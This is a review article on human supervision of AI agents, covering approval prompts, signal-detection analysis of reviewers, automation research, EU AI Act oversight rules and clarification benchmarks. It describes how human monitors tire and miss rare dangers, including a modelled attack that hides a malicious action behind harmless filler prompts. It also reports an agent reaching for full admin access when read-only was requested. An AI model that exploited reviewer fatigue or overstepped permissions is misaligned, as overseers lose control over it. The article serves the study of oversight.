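# Human-in-the-Loop Supervision of AI Agents: Whether It Closes Communication Gaps and Improves Threat Detection

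## What human supervision of an AI agent is and how to tell whether it works

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a database. In human-in-the-loop supervision, a person answers the agent's questions, approves or corrects its actions, or checks its work before that work takes effect. The case for supervision is that agents take wrong actions, some of them irreversible, and developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance because the agent works out the steps for itself.

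Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea of a human in the loop to three older fields. In aviation, the person was there to prevent harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person was there to authorise a grave action, and in machine learning, to supply judgements from which a model could learn. With agents, all three jobs tend to fall to one person, the user, who also has their own task to finish.

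A coding agent is an everyday example. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's machine. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, and shows an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse that action. If a programmer tells the agent to repair a failing test, it might propose an edit, wait for the programmer to allow it, then propose to install a package and wait again. By the end of the day the programmer may have answered a hundred prompts, nearly all for harmless actions, but one may have been for a command to delete a folder that the agent mistakenly treated as temporary.

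Manual mode was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began starting new sessions on most of its plans in a mode where a second model checks actions in the user's place (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). If this checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Passing a decision from an agent or a checker to a person is called escalation.

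### Where a person can act

Besides answering approval prompts, a programmer can supervise an agent by approving its plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and it ordinarily cannot edit anything until the programmer accepts. The programmer sees the whole intention but none of the detail, so, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level command. For example, a programmer could approve a sensible plan to remove old backups, and the agent could then put the wrong folder name in the delete command.

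A person can also supervise an agent by answering its questions, but this settles only the doubts that the agent has noticed and raised. Auto mode makes Claude less likely to stop for clarifying questions, so a user who turns it on to avoid approval prompts also gets fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding.

A person who approves individual actions sees the exact command but usually has little sense of what it is for. Someone watching the agent gets more context by following the trace, the record of the agent's steps and stated reasons, and interrupts when something looks wrong. A person can also check the finished work, for instance by reading a comparison of the files before and after. This catches a bad edit before anyone relies on it, but it is too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

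Real systems combine these kinds of supervision. Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a web browser, lets its user edit the plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and check the final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone buying museum tickets. The user can steer the agent to the museum's official site, click through a page where the agent is stuck, and hold back payment until everything looks right. But if the agent has picked the wrong day, the user has to notice the mistake before any of these controls can help.

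The important difference for safety is that an action requiring prior approval waits if the supervisor does nothing, while an action the supervisor can only monitor and stop goes ahead. A reviewer who clicks "yes" without reading loses this protection, because actions then go ahead unchecked, as they would under monitoring if nobody were watching.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds this difference into a scale of five roles for the user. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take it over at any moment. A consultant gives feedback but may have no means of taking control. An approver approves or rejects the agent's requests, and an observer watches with an off switch. Feng and colleagues treat the choice of role as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make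 a very capable agent consult its user at every step.

Another common set of terms describes the person as "in the loop" (approving each decision), "on the loop" (monitoring and stepping in on exceptions) or "over the loop" (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out these terms, holds that approving each action of an agent on a long task is inherently impossible. That is slightly overstated, since Manual mode comes close to doing it, but the burden does grow with the length of the task. Many organisations have kept tasks short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

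### Two claimed benefits

Supporters of human-in-the-loop supervision expect it to close communication gaps and to improve threat detection.

A communication gap is a difference between what the person wants or knows and what the agent has understood or reported. The agent may misread the request, or its report may leave the person believing something false. Supervision closes such a gap if the work ends up closer to what the person wanted. Counting the agent's questions, or the messages it exchanged with its user, does not show whether that happened.

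Threat detection can mean two things. The first is noticing a dangerous action by the agent itself. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated checker stopped it. The reviewer has to recognise such an action whether it results from an honest misunderstanding, as it seems to have in this case, or from prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants in a page, file or message to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions.

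Threat detection can also mean noticing an outside attack that the agent is helping to find. For example, a security analyst might have an agent investigate alerts from a company's network and report which ones are real intrusions. The analyst has to judge whether the agent's verdict is right, and the worst outcome is that both dismiss a real attack. Someone who is good at spotting a destructive command may not be good at this, so evidence about one kind of threat detection can be applied to the other only with care.

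### Why an approval rate proves nothing

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must pick out a few real problems from many harmless items. Three numbers describe this task. The detection rate is the share of real problems the reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items the reviewer wrongly stops. The base rate is the share of all reviewed items that are real problems.

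Suppose an agent sends 1,000 approval prompts, 5 of them dangerous. An attentive reviewer rejects those 5 and, out of caution, 25 harmless ones. A second reviewer pays no attention and rejects 30 prompts at random. The second reviewer catches an average of 30 × 5/1,000 = 0.15 dangerous prompts, and catches none about six times out of seven.

| | Discerning reviewer | Random reviewer (average) |
|---|---|---|
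| Prompts approved | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 970 of 1,000 (97%) |
| Dangerous prompts rejected | 5 of 5 | 0.15 of 5 |
| Harmless prompts rejected | 25 of 995 | 29.85 of 995 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 3% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.5% | 3% |

The two reviewers have the same approval rate, even though one catches every dangerous prompt and the other is useless at catching them. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because someone who approved everything would make the right decision on 995 prompts, against 975 for the discerning reviewer. Even the discerning reviewer is wrong in five of every six rejections, because harmless prompts are so much more common than dangerous ones.

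The 97% figure is real: Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many of them click through by reflex. But it also grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review. On its own, the rate would prove that dangerous actions got through only if more than 3% of prompts were dangerous. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they clearly push back on some things. However, users can reject a plan as a matter of taste, and plans presumably contain something worth changing far more often than commands do. Telling the two reviewers in the table apart requires knowing which prompts were dangerous, either by planting dangerous prompts or by grading the actions afterwards.

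Signal detection theory, the statistical treatment of such tasks, splits a reviewer's performance into two parts. Sensitivity is the ability to tell problems from harmless items. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before stopping something. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies which look only at accuracy, or at how often people agree with an AI system, can miss a shift in the criterion altogether. With $H$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

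$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve, in standard deviations. For the random reviewer both rates are 3%, so sensitivity $d'$ is zero. The criterion $c$ is 1.9, which is high only because this reviewer seldom stops anything. The discerning reviewer's detection rate of 100% would make the formula infinite. The usual correction adds one half to each count, giving $H$ = 5.5/6 and $F$ = 25.5/996, and a sensitivity of about 3.3. Missing one dangerous prompt would have lowered it to 2.6. Estimates based on five dangerous items are fragile, and many studies of supervision will have this problem because real dangers are rare.

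How readily should a reviewer stop things? The answer depends on the base rate and on the stakes. The best policy is to stop an action when the evidence for danger exceeds the threshold

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{harmless})}{\Pr(\text{dangerous})} \times \frac{V_{\text{pass}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{catch}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $V$ stands for the value of a right decision and $C$ for the cost of a wrong one. In the example harmless prompts outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1. If the stakes on both sides were equal, the reviewer should step in only on evidence that is 199 times as likely from a dangerous command as from a harmless one. If a dangerous command matters a thousand times as much as a needless interruption, the threshold falls to about 0.2, and the reviewer should stop even some commands that look more likely to be safe than not. So the same habit of approving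 nearly everything can be sensible in a disposable test environment and reckless on a live database.

A low detection rate does not show why reviewers missed problems. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between relevant information not reaching the reviewer, the reviewer overlooking it, and the reviewer misreading it. If a prompt shows only the name of a script, for example, a programmer cannot tell what the script deletes, however closely they look. Even a reviewer who understands the problem needs the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. Other failures involve attention. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more prompts, and automation bias, a long-established research finding, is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) concludes that neither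 activity, confidence, nor a correct final result is enough by itself to show that a person is overseeing an agent.

### Better than the AI, or no worse than the person

Detection and false-alarm rates describe the reviewer's performance. Whether supervision is worth having depends on what would happen without it. In a study of physicians, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) propose that oversight may count as successful if the person and AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person unassisted.

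A human-agent pair can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose an agent correctly completes 90 of 100 tasks, a person working alone completes 75, and the two together complete 82. The pair does better than the person but worse than the agent. If the agent alone completed only 50 and the pair 65, the pair would do better than the agent but worse than the person, who still completes 75. Gaube and colleagues use the word "synergy" only when the pair beats both. As agents improve, it becomes easier for the pair to match the person and harder to beat the agent. Where an automated checker is available, a human supervisor should improve on the results of an agent with that checker, not just those of an unguarded agent.

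The comparison should include how much human effort supervision takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work, while the other needed review of 29.6%. If review takes longer than doing the task oneself, it defeats the purpose of using an agent, however many errors it finds.

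### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal duty to supervise AI is in the European Union's AI Act. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in health care. A tool is not high-risk just because it is an agent. *Article 14* (European Commission, official text as amended to July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support,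 a duty that *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) explains for hospitals.

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against automation bias may lead overseers to overcorrect and discount good output. In signal detection terms, overcorrection would lower the criterion for flagging an output without improving sensitivity, so overseers would catch more errors and raise more false alarms. The paper also criticises the Act for placing the duty of awareness on providers, an approach it considers too narrow to address design and context as causes of the bias.

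The high-risk rules do not bind anyone yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

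## What theory predicts about people who watch machines

Long before AI agents existed, engineers put automatic systems in charge of chemical plants and aircraft, usually with a person on hand in case something went wrong. Psychologists found several ways these operators fail, and most current concerns about supervising AI agents extend that work. It helps to distinguish these failures because they need different remedies. For example, a break may help a reviewer who is tired, but it won't help one who has lost track of the task.

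### The ironies of automation

According to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks that proved too hard to automate. Operators usually still have to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

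Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies of plant operators who had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output settled smoothly, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner, and has to step in when the process is going wrong and needs unusual skill. The expert also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. A programmer who looks up from other work to answer an agent's fortieth prompt is in much the same position.

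Bainbridge considered checking a computer's decisions to be the harder problem. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, even though the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The argument has more force when agents do work that their users could not do or follow, and less when checking the work is easier than doing it. For example, a programmer can recognise a command that deletes the wrong folder without being able to write the rest of the agent's code.

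The last of Bainbridge's ironies is that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get little practice. Operators who handle frequent alarms stay in practice through their ordinary work. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies from three fields to look for progress. Technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained.

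Some of Bainbridge's evidence favours automation. In one study, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots reported planning more during an emergency when the autopilot was on, presumably because it freed them from flying. Automating routine work can therefore leave people more attention for unusual problems, provided they use it for that.

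### Awareness and complacency

Operators can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what a system is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people who navigated with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the program failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from working out information to passively taking it in.

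This matters for approval prompts because answering them is largely passive. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a "passive information processor" as someone who follows a computer's actions and accepts or rejects them, which nearly describes a programmer using Manual mode. They also give an example of automation hiding a problem. The autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific kept compensating for a failing engine, so the pilot didn't know about the failure until the autopilot itself failed. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

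To find a better division of labour, Kaber and Endsley gave 30 university students a simulation in which they earned rewards for removing coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen and lost points for boxes that reached it. The students had to plan because they could not remove every box. Ten settings split the work differently, from fully manual to fully automatic, and in some ten-minute trials the automation cut out three times, for a minute each. Students dealt with more boxes when the computer only helped carry out their own plans than when they worked entirely by hand, but fewer when it also helped devise the strategy.

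That seems to favor having the person plan and the machine execute. However, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which also reports on 30 subjects, found that people recovered less well from a failure when the automation had been carrying out the task. A user who approves a plan and lets the agent execute it may therefore benefit while the agent works normally but recover less well when it fails. Both experiments used short simulations, so they cannot show what happens when someone supervises an agent for months.

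Complacency is a different failure, in which a person could spot the problem but has stopped looking because the machine has been right for so long. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. The effect depended on what else people had to do. When monitoring the system was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the automation's reliability made no difference. If the same holds for agents, tests in which volunteers only review will overstate how well supervisors perform, since the usual supervisor is a user who also has other work to do.

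### Long watches and rare problems

Watching also becomes harder over time. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950 to claim that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An approval prompt differs from such a display because the person has to answer it, but they can click "allow" without paying attention. Plant managers used to make operators log their readings, which takes more thought than clicking, and Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

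People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The targets were no harder to see, but people had come to expect not to find any.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis of this research. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a search with rare targets and one in which about half the trials had a target. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change.

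Under the standard formulas, a reviewer with a sensitivity $d'$ of 2.5 and a neutral criterion has a detection rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. If the criterion rises by one unit and sensitivity stays the same, detection falls to 60% and false alarms to about 1%, so the reviewer misses 40% of problems instead of 11%. Part of this shift is reasonable, since a higher criterion is justified when problems are rare, but it becomes dangerous if the reviewer applies it out of habit, without considering how much harm a missed problem could do.

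Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger, by about one standard deviation, when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Users of agents get similar feedback whenever they approve a harmless command and the work carries on. An approved command whose damage stays hidden for a week will at first look harmless too. In some other tasks, where people sort items one at a time without feedback, researchers have found that people do the opposite and widen their idea of a problem as real examples become scarce. A reviewer who never learns the outcome might therefore start blocking trivial things.

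The meta-analysis has weaknesses. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that journals favor striking results, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Still, the effect also appears outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one session. The hospital's expert readers had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily practice than the six radiologists did in the session.

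How often people catch a problem may depend on how rare that kind of problem is, as well as on how rare problems are overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from the game Airport Scanner, in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the gap may come from lack of practice at recognising the rarest items. Either way, a programmer who often sees an agent edit the wrong file might reliably catch that mistake but miss the agent's first attempt to send a password to an outside server.

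*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty responses they can correct if given the chance. That would favour a short delay before an approved action runs, so that the reviewer can withdraw approval. The delay would not help a reviewer who does not understand the command. Most of this research also concerns finding an object in a picture, while judging a shell command depends more on understanding than on looking.

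### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned the idea of fatigue into a model of agent supervision. An automated checker gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run at once, and the rest go to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on $\ell$, the number of reviews so far:

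$$r(\ell) = \max\left(r_{\min},\ 1 - \text{slope} \times \max(0, \ell - C)\right)$$

Here $C$ is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they begin to tire. Turan set the slope at 0.02, so each review beyond capacity lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches the floor $r_{\min}$, set at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

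Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions and counted how many dangerous ones the checker or the tired reviewer let through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send to the person | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, sending the reviewer every action was less safe than sending about two thirds of them. A simpler case shows why. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous and spread evenly, to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. If the reviewer sees all 100, their average reliability is 56%, and they catch between five and six of the dangerous ones. If a perfect checker first clears 50 harmless actions, the reviewer's average reliability on the remaining 50 rises to 87%, and they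 catch nearly nine. Even a checker that wrongly cleared three dangerous actions would give a slightly better result than full review.

But if the checker clears 50 actions at random, it lets five dangerous ones through, and the reviewer catches only about four of the other five. Full review is then the better policy, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five. The result therefore requires that reviewers tire and that the checker be good enough at picking out harmless actions. Under those conditions, the curve follows from the arithmetic, and Turan openly calls it a modelling result.

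The study had no human participants. Turan chose the capacity, slope and floor without fitting them to anyone's behaviour, and the formula has no term for rest, so breaks and sleep have no effect. It also assumes that fresh reviewers never make mistakes, which is too generous. Turan chose hard cases for the test and counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, whereas nearly all actions in everyday use are harmless. The paper reports only moderate agreement about risk among reviewers, but those reviewers were three personas played by a language model. The percentages in the table are little evidence about real programmers, although the trade-off they illustrate is plausible.

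The same assumptions imply that an attacker could tire a reviewer on purpose. Turan imagines someone who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the checker sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless filler actions produce 44 prompts. The malicious action then arrives at about the 45th review, when the chance of missing it is 40%. If the checker sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 fillers before the reviewer begins to tire. This delays the attack, but around 250 fillers still reduce the reviewer's performance to its lowest level.

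Sending reviewers fewer harmless prompts should help whether they miss threats because they are tired or because threats are rare, so the policy's success would not show which was the cause. Other tests could separate the two explanations. Rest should help a tired reviewer but do little for one who has learned to expect no danger. Adding dangerous prompts as tests would increase a tired reviewer's workload, but might make a reviewer who had stopped expecting danger more attentive.

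### Does supervision wear out the supervisor?

Turan's reviewer tires during a job. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents does longer-lasting damage by eroding the skills needed to supervise them. This is Bainbridge's point about manual skill, applied to judgement. People who delegate work to an agent get less practice at looking for evidence, comparing explanations and doubting a first answer, so they get worse at all three. Beginners may never learn these skills. Experts are vulnerable too, especially just outside their speciality, as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

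Supervisors then rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents whose work is easy to approve, whether or not it is right. Later supervisors would then find the agents' faults harder to see.

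Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns results for its user to evaluate, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions within a long plan already under way. They add that capabilities are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and only help people who still examine them critically. The third is that better-aligned agents will make supervision unnecessary. The researchers answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents, and that training on user preferences cannot solve the problem if users prefer agreeable, confident output.

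The first objection deserves more weight than the paper gives it. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence comes from related activities. For instance, it cites early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged. Neither shows that people who supervise agents for a year catch fewer errors than they did at the start. Bainbridge's remark about frequent alarms also suggests that the decline should be worst with agents that rarely fail, because someone who reads an agent's changes closely and often finds mistakes is practising the skill that supervision needs. The paper describes the feedback loop as a possibility and gives no case in which one has occurred.

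### Predictions that data could test

The theories make claims that studies of real supervisors could confirm or refute:

- With the share of dangerous actions held constant, people will catch fewer of them as they answer more prompts, and rest will restore much of the loss. Experimenters have measured such a decline over a session, and usage records show code reviewers drifting towards approval, but neither result alone proves that fatigue is the cause.
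- People will miss more of the same dangerous actions when those actions are rarer, and will raise fewer false alarms as well. If false alarms stay level or rise while detection falls, the rare-target effect cannot be the whole explanation.
- Reviewers who have another task to finish will catch fewer problems than reviewers who only review, and the gap will widen when the agent has a long record of success.
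- Beyond some number of prompts, a good checker that sends people fewer of them will reduce the total danger let through, including what the checker itself misses. If full review still does best after hundreds of prompts, reviewers do not tire in the way Turan assumes, or the checker is too weak.
- People who do part of the work themselves will recover from an agent's failure faster than people who only approve its actions.
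- After months of supervising agents, people will do worse at unaided work, and at finding planted errors, than equally experienced colleagues who kept practising. If the two groups perform alike, the central claim of Mitchell and colleagues is wrong or the effect is too small to matter.

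## Benchmarks and user studies of communication between people and agents

Researchers usually study whether people can repair an agent's misunderstandings by creating the misunderstandings themselves. They take a task with complete instructions and a result that a program can check, such as a bug report with its tests, and delete some details from the instructions. The agent attempts the shortened version alone, then again with a user who knows the missing details and will answer questions. The difference in success is the gain from communication. A further run with the complete instructions shows how well the agent could have done if it had understood everything from the start.

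In most of these tests, another language model simulates the user. This makes thousands of runs affordable and keeps the answers consistent, but it removes many of the difficulties of dealing with a real person.

Communication can fail because the agent doesn't ask about a detail it lacks, because it asks and then doesn't use the answer, or because it doesn't report something the user needs to know. These failures need separate remedies. Training an agent to ask more questions, for instance, will not make it use the answers.

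### What an answer is worth

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten 500 real reports of software problems, removing code snippets and error messages in particular. A simulated user answered the models' questions using only the full report. When required to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more problems than they did from the shortened reports alone, but significantly fewer than they did from the full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full reports, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54%. The largest improvement from asking was 74% in relative terms, which is equivalent to a success rate rising by 15 percentage points, from 20% to about 35%.

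*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide whether to ask questions. People planted three to five gaps in each of its 300 tasks, half of which are software repairs and half database queries. One task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop has to be. Other gaps are vague or contradictory instructions. A simulated user gives the stored answer if a question targets a gap, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

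| Model | Task type | Passed with full information | Passed when able to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
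| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without being able to ask questions, so agents working alone score close to zero by design. Asking therefore raises Claude Opus 4.6's score by roughly 34 to 39 percentage points on database tasks and by under 10 on software tasks.

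The scoring is also strict, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, independently. It will ask about all four in 14% of attempts, and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The 36% figure is close to Claude's actual result, so Claude's low pass rate is compatible with noticing most gaps. In everyday work, an agent that asked about three details out of four might still save its user a lot of correction.

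Magentic-UI, Microsoft Research's web-browsing system, lets users edit its plan as well as answer its questions. A lead agent drafts the plan and assigns the steps to other agents that browse, write code or handle files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested the system in *Magentic-UI* on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools. It answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks, so much of the gain presumably came from other kinds of input, such as the user's comments on the plan. The test shows that the system can use good information, but it did not measure whether real users would supply that information or notice wrong answers.

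### Agents that don't ask

The last column of the table is the clearest evidence that agents ask too few questions. The two GPT models asked about at most 27% of the gaps, and every model asked about fewer than half of the gaps in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents know common programming practice so well that they fill gaps with standard choices, even when the user wanted something else.

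Agents also discover many gaps only after they start work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Contradictions were easiest to spot in advance, since the conflicting statements often appeared in the instructions. A user who answers questions or approves a plan before work begins will therefore miss many of the misunderstandings that arise later.

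Telling agents to ask questions helps some of them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave models a random mix of full and shortened reports and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on about 44% of the shortened reports when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear. When told that asking was critical to success, it missed 18% and asked needlessly on about 3% of the full ones. Llama 3.1 missed only 6% under the same strong instruction, but it also asked on about 93% of the full reports. If a shortened report is the "problem" to detect, Claude's sensitivity $d'$ under the strong instruction was about 2.8 and Llama's was about 0.1, which means Llama asked almost indiscriminately. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the instructions.

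Those models are now old, but *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found similar reluctance in newer ones. The benchmark has 538 tasks in desktop software, including the 3D program Blender. In 152 of them, a simulated user may answer questions, interrupt the agent partway through, or request changes when it says it has finished. GPT-5.4 completed 31.6% of the standard tasks and 27.6% of the interactive ones. The two sets contain different tasks, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of having a user.

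In the interactive set, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 did best when the user gave a specific correction and worst when the agent had to ask for something. Kimi had instructions to ask a precise question if details were missing, yet agents often went ahead on their first guess. Some of the difference may come from task difficulty, but the pattern is still awkward for supervision because an agent that handles corrections well but rarely asks questions leaves the user to find the misunderstanding.

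This reluctance seems to be partly a result of training. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward for each question that addressed a gap and a smaller penalty for each that didn't. The model then asked better questions and passed more of the tasks it hadn't trained on. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had apparently learned something general about when to ask.

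### Agents that don't use the answer

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) separated the quality of an agent's questions from the quality of what it wrote afterwards. Each of the 341 tasks begins with a very short idea for a game, a small app or a website. The agent can question a simulated user for up to 20 rounds before it writes a requirements document. Each reference document contains 193 requirements on average. A judging model gives 1 point for each requirement the agent's document covers, 0 for each it omits and −1 for each it violates, and the score is the average of these points.

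A third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions uncovered at least one requirement, the highest share of any model tested, but its documents scored only 0.36. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share, at 20%, yet wrote the best documents, which scored 0.73. Chen and colleagues conclude that asking good questions and combining the answers are distinct abilities.

Good guessing may also be part of the explanation. With expert users, GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after two or three rounds, and each question uncovered an average of 1.4 requirements, so most of its document must have come from its own ideas about what such software needs. The same model played the user, which may have helped it. Guessing works for requirements that most customers share, but a user with an unusual need has more reason to want questions. Chen and colleagues did find that questions consistently improved the documents and helped the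 agents write the code.

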